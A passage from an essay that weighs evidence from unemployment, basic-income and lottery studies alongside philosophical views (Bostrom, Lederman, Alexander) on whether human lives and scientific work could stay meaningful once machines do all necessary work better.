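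Kasy and Lehner paired the 62 initial participants with similar people and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months earlier. They compared the two groups in February 2021, when only the early group had jobs. Scores for Jahoda's five benefits run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect.

| What a job gives | Still waiting | In the programme | Probability by chance |
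|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

All five scores went up, but only 43 people answered these questions, and the evidence is reasonably strong only for recognition. The early group's average income also rose, from €888 to €1,280 a month, so this comparison, unlike the refugee experiment, can't separate the effects of work from those of money. Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with unemployed people in other towns and found that the gains largely lasted into later years. They found signs that people waiting for a job already felt better because they knew one was coming.

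A job guarantee would survive superintelligence if people were willing to pay for it. Participants chose some of the projects themselves, such as refurbishing the local museum, and a town may want its own people to do such work even if a machine would do it better. But recognition depends on what the neighbours think of the job. If they came to see the museum project as a kindness to the people doing it, the job might feel more like being given cash than like working.

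### Enough money and no need to work

People who become rich by chance do better than Keynes feared. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied Swedish lottery winners and found that those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives many years later. Most winners kept working, though a little less. This could mean that work gives them something besides money, or only that most prizes are too small to live on for life.

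In trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached, people have also mostly kept working. Finland's trial gave randomly chosen unemployed people a payment that they could keep if they found a job. They reported better well-being than people on ordinary benefits, though few of those invited answered the survey. Cash did little in the refugee experiment, but the Finnish trial compared the payment with benefits that came with paperwork and duties, so recipients may have gained from freedom from supervision as well as from security. Both results fit the findings on German pensioners, who also felt better when nobody was checking on them.

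### Which losses would remain

Losing *social standing* would probably matter less if everyone lost their jobs together. The norm that Hetschko and colleagues describe makes people ashamed of not working because most others work. If hardly anyone worked, the shame should fade, though probably slowly, and people who grew up believing that adults must earn their keep might never lose it. People without jobs could be worse off while half the population still works than after almost everyone has stopped.

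*Company* might even be easier to find. The sociologists Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in 2014 that unemployed Americans, like people with jobs, felt better at weekends. They had no work to rest from, so this was probably because their friends and family were free. If everyone were free all week, people without jobs would not have to wait for the weekend to see others. They would still have to arrange to meet, without a workplace to bring them together, and shy people might find this hard.

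People without paid work would still lack *structure* if they did nothing about it, but school, religion, sport and children all give shape to a week. The German pensioners seem to have managed, unlike the men of Marienthal, who were poor, had nowhere to go and didn't know when their unemployment would end.

*Usefulness* is the hardest to replace, because the machines would take it away from everyone at once. If the refugee experiment is a guide, people want to provide for their families, and an unconditional payment can't give them that. In Restrepo's economy a person might still earn a wage, but everybody would know that her family could live on its share of the machines' output without her wage. She could be useful in other ways, as the women of Marienthal were when they kept their households going, but a machine could also do most of what people do for one another at home.

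The biologist's loss would then be a stronger form of a loss that many people already know. Her work was useful to her patients' families and to her own household, and the machine's answer ends its usefulness to the families before it affects her household. A Swedish lottery winner who keeps his job as a nurse is still useful to his patients, even though he no longer needs his wages.

### What people expect

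Opinion surveys record people's fears, which may not come true. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Americans were much more likely to expect AI to weaken people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships than to improve it. In an Elon University survey the same year, more technology experts expected AI to harm people's sense of identity and purpose by 2035 than to benefit it. The experts who study technology for a living may know more than most people about machines, but not about how people recover from losing a role. People often misjudge how they will feel, and few respondents had gone long without being needed.

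The people in the better studies had lived that way while most other people worked. Jobs were scarce throughout the refugee camps, but people outside produced the food the refugees depended on. The German pensioners lived on contributions from younger workers, and the lottery winners could go back to a job if they got bored. Some of their unhappiness came from being left out, and it would disappear if nobody worked. But some of their contentment may also have depended on other people's work. A pensioner can enjoy doing nothing useful partly because she knows that other people are running the hospital, and that people like her used to.

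## Whether these motives are enough for a meaningful life

Pensioners and lottery winners show that people can feel well when nobody needs their work. It is less clear that their lives are meaningful, or that many of them would spend their free time on science. Someone who asks whether curiosity, achievement and the other motives would be "enough" could mean any of three things:

- *Enough to continue*: some people would still do science.
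- *Enough to satisfy*: the people who did it would be content.
- *Enough for meaning*: doing it would make their lives meaningful, or go a good part of the way.

Having a motive to do science doesn't guarantee satisfaction or a meaningful life, and having either of those doesn't guarantee the other two. A mathematician could carry on out of habit and hate it, and George Bailey, in Smuts's example, had a meaningful life that gave him no satisfaction.

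Science could continue with very few people. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 860. If nine in ten quit once they could no longer earn a salary or make discoveries, nearly 900,000 would remain, and people who never had the time or money to study could join them. The number would fall close to zero only if Gowers is right to fear that hardly anyone will want to spend years becoming an expert.

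Satisfying these people is harder. The mathematicians who wrote testimonies in October could all have gone on doing mathematics, yet many of them were miserable. But in the most extreme future Bostrom imagines, people could easily become satisfied by altering their own minds. The writer Calum Chace, in a review of *Deep Utopia*, points out that someone could meet the subjectivist's standard of meaning just by adjusting her psychology. She might then be happy with the life that the legal scholar Richard Posner warned about, "brawling, stealing, over-eating, drinking and sleeping late". If a pill could make the biologist content to discover nothing, she would probably hesitate to take it. Her hesitation would be hard to explain unless she wanted her work to be worthwhile as well as to feel worthwhile.

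### The six motives and three accounts of meaning

The table covers the hardest case, in which machines are safe, plentiful and faster than people at answering every question. "Passes" means that, according to that account, the motive could still make a scientist's life more meaningful.

| Motive | Subjectivist: she must care | Objectivist: it must be good | Hybrid: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a difference | Depends on whether caring counts when she can't succeed | Fails | Fails |
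| Curiosity | Passes, if she wants to understand | Depends on whether it is good to understand what others already know | Depends on the same |
| Achievement | Passes, if she values the struggle | Depends on whether difficulty is good when nobody needs the product | Depends on the same |
| Status | Passes, for those who win it | Fails | Fails |
| Legacy | Passes, if anyone takes up what she leaves | Depends on whether a tradition is good when nobody needs what it makes | Depends on the same |
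| Fear of the future | Passes, if she endorses the aim | Passes while the danger lasts | Passes while the danger lasts, if she endorses the aim |

Subjectivists disagree about the motive of making a difference. For Frankfurt, caring is enough, so the biologist loses nothing when a machine cures the families she cares about. That seems too generous, since she has nothing left to do for them. Taylor's Sisyphus could satisfy his passion for rolling stones by rolling them. If the gods had given him a passion for building temples, he would have been miserable as soon as Heracles arrived. So a subjectivist who wants people to be fulfilled should say that this motive fails whenever a person has set her heart on an outcome. The motive also fails for objectivists. Smuts would credit the biologist with good she actually caused, but if the families already have their treatment when she finishes, her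 finding does nothing more for them.

Of the doubtful entries, those for curiosity have the strongest case. Imagine two retired sisters who are equally happy, healthy and loved. One has spent ten years learning from a machine how cells work, and the other has spent them watching quiz shows. Most people would think the first sister had gained something worth having, although she added nothing to human knowledge, but they might not agree that it made her life more *meaningful*. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fall short on Metz's theory, which requires a meaningful life to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. But Bostrom points out that people could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities than they have now, and asks why that isn't enough.

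Understanding science is probably enough to give a life some meaning, but less than a discoverer's life has. People admire Darwin's life for what he found. They think it is good for someone to read him and understand natural selection, but they rarely call a person's life meaningful for that alone. Since meaning comes in degrees, the first sister can have some of what Darwin had.

Achievement looks like a weaker source of meaning. Some philosophers who reject Danaher's utopia of games imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's stone roll down a million times and then stay at the top. Sisyphus is now playing a game in Suits's sense, because he has a reachable goal and an enormous unnecessary obstacle, but they doubt that his life has become meaningful. A defender of games could reply that pushing a stone takes little besides stamina. If Sisyphus had to solve a million different problems, each of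 which taught him something he needed for the next, his life would look much better. But much of that improvement seems to come from what he learns, so the defence relies on the value of understanding.

The value of a legacy also depends largely on the worth of what is passed on. Each generation could teach the next to repeat Hurlinger's walk on his hands from Vienna to Paris, and after three centuries the feat would not be much more worthwhile. A biologist who keeps her field alive does something better if biology is worth understanding. On the objectivist and hybrid accounts, then, the three motives that could last all depend largely on whether it is good to understand things that machines have already discovered.

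### Lederman's dread

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, asks what people would lose if machines did everything better in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He has had fits of dread about once a week since ChatGPT was released. His family treated scientists as heroes and discoveries as the great prizes of life. A place can be seen for the first time only once, and he compares today's researchers to Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole a month apart in the last years before explorers took to aeroplanes and airships.

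Lederman decides that there is no reason to think this loss is irreparable. Alexander Fleming saved a vast number of lives by discovering penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, so Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about.

The example shows that being first doesn't matter in itself, but it is less comforting for the biologist. The alien never sent any penicillin to Earth, so Fleming still had patients to save, whereas a machine that finds a treatment first also delivers it first. Lederman recognises this and turns to service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service, unlike discovery, is clearly good in itself. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", a factory manager promises that robots will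 end poverty and free everyone from labour, and his engineer objects that "there was something good in service".

Lederman agrees that the end of service would be a loss, but he disagrees with what he calls hardline pessimists, who think nothing could make up for it. He says they forget how bad most work is, and gives the example of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan. Luo couldn't find a job that left him any free time, so he quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice" that many overworked young people in China took up. Lederman also thinks it is somewhat narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. In place of service he expects love and friendship, works of art better than any that exist now, journeys to Mars, and projects that people choose for themselves. He adds the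 work of shaping one's own character, which he thinks no machine can take away.

A reader of the blog called this view sheltered, because most people outside universities need objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse than others at getting value from hobbies, because they love their jobs so much. Another reader, retired for more than four years, wrote that he watches films, plays video games, doesn't look for meaning and is happy. His experience supports Lederman on whether people would be satisfied, but he more or less concedes the point about meaning.

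Lederman also moves between two questions, whether a world without necessary work would be better overall and whether people's lives in it would be as meaningful. He argues that such a world could be better, but that might be true because it had no cancer, even if people's lives were less meaningful. Art and holidays on Mars could make up for a loss of meaning without restoring it, just as a good salary can make up for a dull job without making it less dull.

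### Bostrom's five rings

Bostrom's answer to the loss of purpose has what The Independent calls "five rings of defence", which he adds one at a time:

1. *Pleasure*, which advanced technology could provide safely and in almost any amount.
2. *Texture of experience*, or having something worth taking pleasure in, such as beauty or a truth that one understands.
3. *Activity for its own sake*, so that people do things as well as contemplate them.
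4. *Artificial purpose*, which comes from setting oneself a goal and ruling out the shortcuts, as golfers do.
5. *Sociocultural entanglement*, or purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions.

In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom says that pleasure might turn out to be the most important thing, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried it. The first two rings could easily satisfy people. Activity and artificial purpose cover most of what earlier philosophers have said about games. The last ring adds something new by giving a person a reason she didn't make up.

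In Bostrom's example, A cares about B, and B wants A to do a certain thing herself, so a machine can't do it for her. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, offers a more natural case. If someone asks a friend to speak at his wedding and the friend has a machine write the speech, the groom may feel let down, however good the speech is. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review, finds Bostrom's bare version "a little gimmicky", since one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, just so that the climber has someone to save from sadness. Bostrom himself admits that the example is a bit hokey. But the wedding case isn't contrived, because the couple would want to hear from their friend even if the machines had never existed.

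Another person's wish could give some scientists a purpose. If the biologist's old supervisor wanted her to finish the work they had started together, only she could fulfil that wish. But few scientists have someone who wants this of them, and the wish would not apply to the next generation unless people kept passing it down.

Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet" values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which are always there but can't be seen in daylight. He thinks it would be right to give them more weight once war and disease are gone. The comparison undermines this claim, because stars don't get brighter at sunset. If finishing a piece of research gracefully was a minor reason for doing it in 2020, we need an explanation of why it would become a major one once the major reasons were gone. People would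 certainly notice it more, and that might be enough to show that they would have something to do.

*Deep Utopia* uses the term *intrinsification* for when people come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. John Stuart Mill described the same process in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it buys, but many people come to love having it. The biologist may have started studying nerve cells to help the families and then grown fond of the cells. If so, she still has a motive to study them after the families are cured.

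Intrinsification explains why people would go on doing many things that no longer served a purpose. It doesn't show that those things are worth doing, since the miser came to love money by the same process. Intrinsification may also reverse. Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, a review of Bostrom's book, reports his finding that people value many activities in large part for their usefulness, even when they think they value them for their own sake, and that these activities lose their appeal when one's presence no longer helps. A scientist may not find out whether she loves the work for its own sake until the machine answers her question. A child born later would never have done biology for a practical reason, so she would have to learn to love it from someone who had, or from someone taught by that person.

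Hammerton thinks Bostrom's discussion is rich but incomplete. He writes that Bostrom suggests wonderful experiences might compensate for a shortage of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. He adds that Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which people could have meaningful lives without producing any good, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. On that theory, meaning comes from a purpose that fills much of a person's life and gets its importance from beyond her everyday existence. Religious devotion fits this description well, but a hobby hardly does.

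The economist Robin Hanson objects to the question itself. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that Bostrom asks how people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, would want to live, and so has little to say about honour or having countless descendants. Hanson expects values to change as much as technology does. He recalls that people in the Soviet Union once hoped to find aliens because they assumed such clever beings would be communists. He is probably right that people in 500 years won't worry about the things Bostrom worries about. But someone choosing now whether to bring about such a world can only use the values she has. The approval of future people is little comfort if they approve because they have forgotten something important.

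Bostrom mentions briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and another reviewer, on the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks this is a stronger argument than his main ones. Buddhist monks have tried to want less for 2,500 years, and few people call their lives meaningless. But many monks have a demanding aim, to free themselves from craving, and nobody else can achieve it for them.

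### Part-time care and other people's discoveries

A more conventional proposal, which its proponents call humanistic, comes from the philosophers who doubt that Sisyphus's million pushes would help him. They accept that people would lose important sources of meaning along with their jobs. In their view, a person can rationally try to bring something about only if she has a realistic chance of success. If machines do all the research, the biologist can't sensibly try to find the cure, so she loses the striving as well as the achievement. They argue that games don't fill this gap, because Danaher defines his games as activities that the players know to be trivial.

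Instead, they propose that people look for meaning in helping others and in learning. They expect nursing, teaching, childcare and therapy to remain human work, because they see no good evidence that machines could come to have feelings. A society made rich by machines could afford far more of this work and divide it into small part-time jobs. For the rest of the week, people could study science and enjoy art that others had made. Studying takes effort, so it is hardly passive. They blame the modern West, especially its Protestant ethic, for the idea that only producing things counts. Aristotle, by contrast, thought the best life was one of contemplation.

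They don't recommend that everyone take up research. If billions of people wrote papers, nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of them, and research that no one reads hardly advances the truth. They also admit that people with no gift for caring and no interest in science or art would have less meaning in their lives than others, though better schools might reduce the gap.

There may not be enough demand for care to occupy everyone who wants to provide it. Suppose five billion adults each work six hours a week in these jobs, and one billion people are young, old or ill enough to want their help. Each of those people would receive 30 hours of attention a week, which is more than many of them would like. Some might accept it mainly to give the carers something to do, in which case the carers would be receiving a kindness as much as giving one.

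The proposal also depends on patients caring whether their nurse has feelings. Greenberg told Bostrom that a conversation with a machine would lose much of its meaning for him if the machine weren't conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop asking whether their companions are conscious, and that some artificial companions might be conscious anyway. If he is right, the proposal has to rely on study and art, and so depends on the value of understanding as much as the doubtful entries in the table do.

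### Being needed and being wanted

Most people get most of their meaning from outside science. Whether they can keep it seems to depend on whether others need only the result of what they do or want them in particular to do it. Families affected by a disease need a treatment, and it makes no difference to their health who finds it. A couple getting married may want a particular friend to speak at the wedding and not accept anyone else. Machines can replace people in the first case by supplying the result, but in the second only by changing what people want.

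*Love and friendship* mostly involve being wanted. Nozick observed in *The Examined Life* (1989) that someone in love doesn't look to trade up, even for a person who has more of the qualities she fell for. But friends are also useful to one another. A friend of Greenberg's told him that she would still rather talk to him about her problems than to an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends. He found this a little frightening. If people took all their problems to machines, they might stay friends but have fewer occasions to talk.

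*Care* is more vulnerable to machines that do it better. In Bostrom's utopia, an artificial nanny, which Arena Magazine describes as "flawed in all the right ways", might raise a child better than the parents could. Lederman recounts the uncomfortable conclusion that a parent who snaps at a child when the nanny wouldn't is selfishly getting in the nanny's way. He thinks the question is hard, and suggests that for small daily needs, the value of people helping each other may outweigh their doing it worse. A child who already loves her father will want him at bedtime even if the machine reads better. But children become attached to whoever looks after them, so a father who hopes his child will want him later has to care for her even when he isn't needed. If he hands over every bedtime from birth, she may not ask for him.

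*Faith* is the source that depends least on being needed. Alexander points out that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur. Christian theologians have long taught that God needs nothing, so believers have centuries of practice in serving someone who doesn't need their help. One of Alexander's doubts is that a superintelligence might work out which religion is true, and worship might then feel like filing a tax return. This is a real threat to people for whom faith means trusting without proof, though some of them would welcome the proof. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. Believers can answer this more easily, since they also pray to give thanks, and they would still pray about the death of a parent at 95 unless machines had ended death too.

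As in science, better machines would affect enjoying art and making it differently. People could enjoy far better novels and paintings than they have now, but hardly anyone would choose a human novelist's books for being the best available. She could still write for readers who wanted to know how a person like them understood life. A scarf that someone knitted for her brother would be even harder for a machine to replace, since he wants one that she made.

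*Political life* is unusual because machines can't replace people in it without changing what it is, as in Heidari and Mohseni's example of the election. Alexander thinks Bostrom neglects this source of meaning, and gives an example of the questions that would remain. Some people might want zones where no machine would rescue them, so that climbing a mountain there was dangerous. Somebody would have to decide whether a climber who changed her mind at the bottom of a crevasse could call for help. There might be enough such questions to occupy a few million people who enjoy committee work. Casting one vote among hundreds of millions wouldn't fill anyone's week, though, and politics might get nastier if it became the only place where people could still win something that mattered.

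### Three lives

Suppose the machine answers the biologist's question when she is 44. Her nine years of work can no longer do for the families what she intended, so on the objectivist and hybrid accounts it loses some of its meaning. Some remains. If the machine used her data, she helped to cause the cure, and if it didn't, she still worked hard and well at something that deserved it. She may come to understand the cells better than she would have alone. If the families want a person to explain the treatment and answer for it, they will want her in particular, because she spent nine years on their disease. The next biologist won't have that history with them. What science still offers her could probably be enough for a meaningful life if she also has people she loves, but she may never again be as satisfied as she was the week before the machine's answer.

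A man who drives a bus, coaches a children's football team on Saturdays and looks after his mother can have a meaningful life without caring about science or gaining anything from the six motives for doing it. He would lose his job when machines drove better than he did, and might be glad. The danger for him is that if a machine lifted his mother more gently and never forgot her tablets, he could stop visiting, and some weeks he would. His reason for visiting would have to change from her needing care to her liking to see him. Many sons already make this change when a parent moves into a good nursing home, and some enjoy visiting more once they no longer have to do the washing.

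A girl born twenty years after the change is harder to judge. She has never expected anyone to need her work. She might study cells with a machine as her teacher, play in a band, argue about the rescue zones and love her family, and feel nothing missing. Bostrom uses children and retired people as precedents, since they already live without necessary work. But children are usually preparing to be useful, and retired people usually have been, so neither group has spent a whole life without necessary work. For a subjectivist, her contentment is enough to make her life meaningful. Anyone else has to ask whether she lacks something she doesn't know about.

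### Grief and lasting lack

Lederman describes a loss of the first sort, which belongs to a transition. His wife's family comes from Sellero, a village in the Italian Alps where the dialect is dying. The dialect has words for chestnuts at every stage, such as *tetighe* for boiled ones, and each hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures had its own name. Young people now go up by car, too fast to name the places, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people grieve for this, but they remember when they couldn't be sure of a meal, and he has never heard them wish to go back. He thinks his own grief for necessary work is of this kind, and that it is reasonable and may last the rest of his life, but that his grandchildren won't share it.

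Another of his examples should worry him more. In 1873 the British mathematician William Shanks published 707 digits of π that he had calculated by hand, and he later spent years of mornings on a table about prime numbers that a 1940s machine could have made in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but doesn't miss calculating by hand. Mathematicians didn't miss it either, because they could move on to harder things. Similarly, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines hunter-gatherers thinking that life without hunting would be meaningless, but their descendants took up farming, which other people needed. So the earlier transitions are good evidence that people get over losing a particular kind of useful work, but hardly any evidence about losing all of it.

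A loss would be permanent if people who had never known the thing still had good reason to want it. Usefulness may be one such loss, and Lederman raises another possible one, which he calls the core of his dread. He says he is no star, but he understands enough of what the stars do to feel part of a common effort to advance knowledge. He fears that the machines' projects will be as far beyond him as ours are beyond a cockroach. If he is right, the loss would not fade with his generation, since people born after the change couldn't follow those projects either. Good teaching might let them understand a great deal, but not necessarily enough to feel that the effort was also theirs.

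Neither the old nor the young are reliable judges of this. The biologist grew up admiring discoverers, and might mistake the end of her own way of life for the end of meaning. The girl might not miss something valuable because she never had the chance to have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The girl never had to adjust her wishes, but her contentment is just as poor a guide to the value of what she lacks.

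People's choices might be a better guide to whether the wish to be needed would last. Alexander imagines people leaving utopia for a farming village where they would go hungry if the corn failed. A few would surely try it for the adventure. But if a large share of those born after machines took over the work kept moving to places where others depended on them, and stayed through a bad harvest, that would suggest the wish was more than a habit their grandparents had picked up at work.
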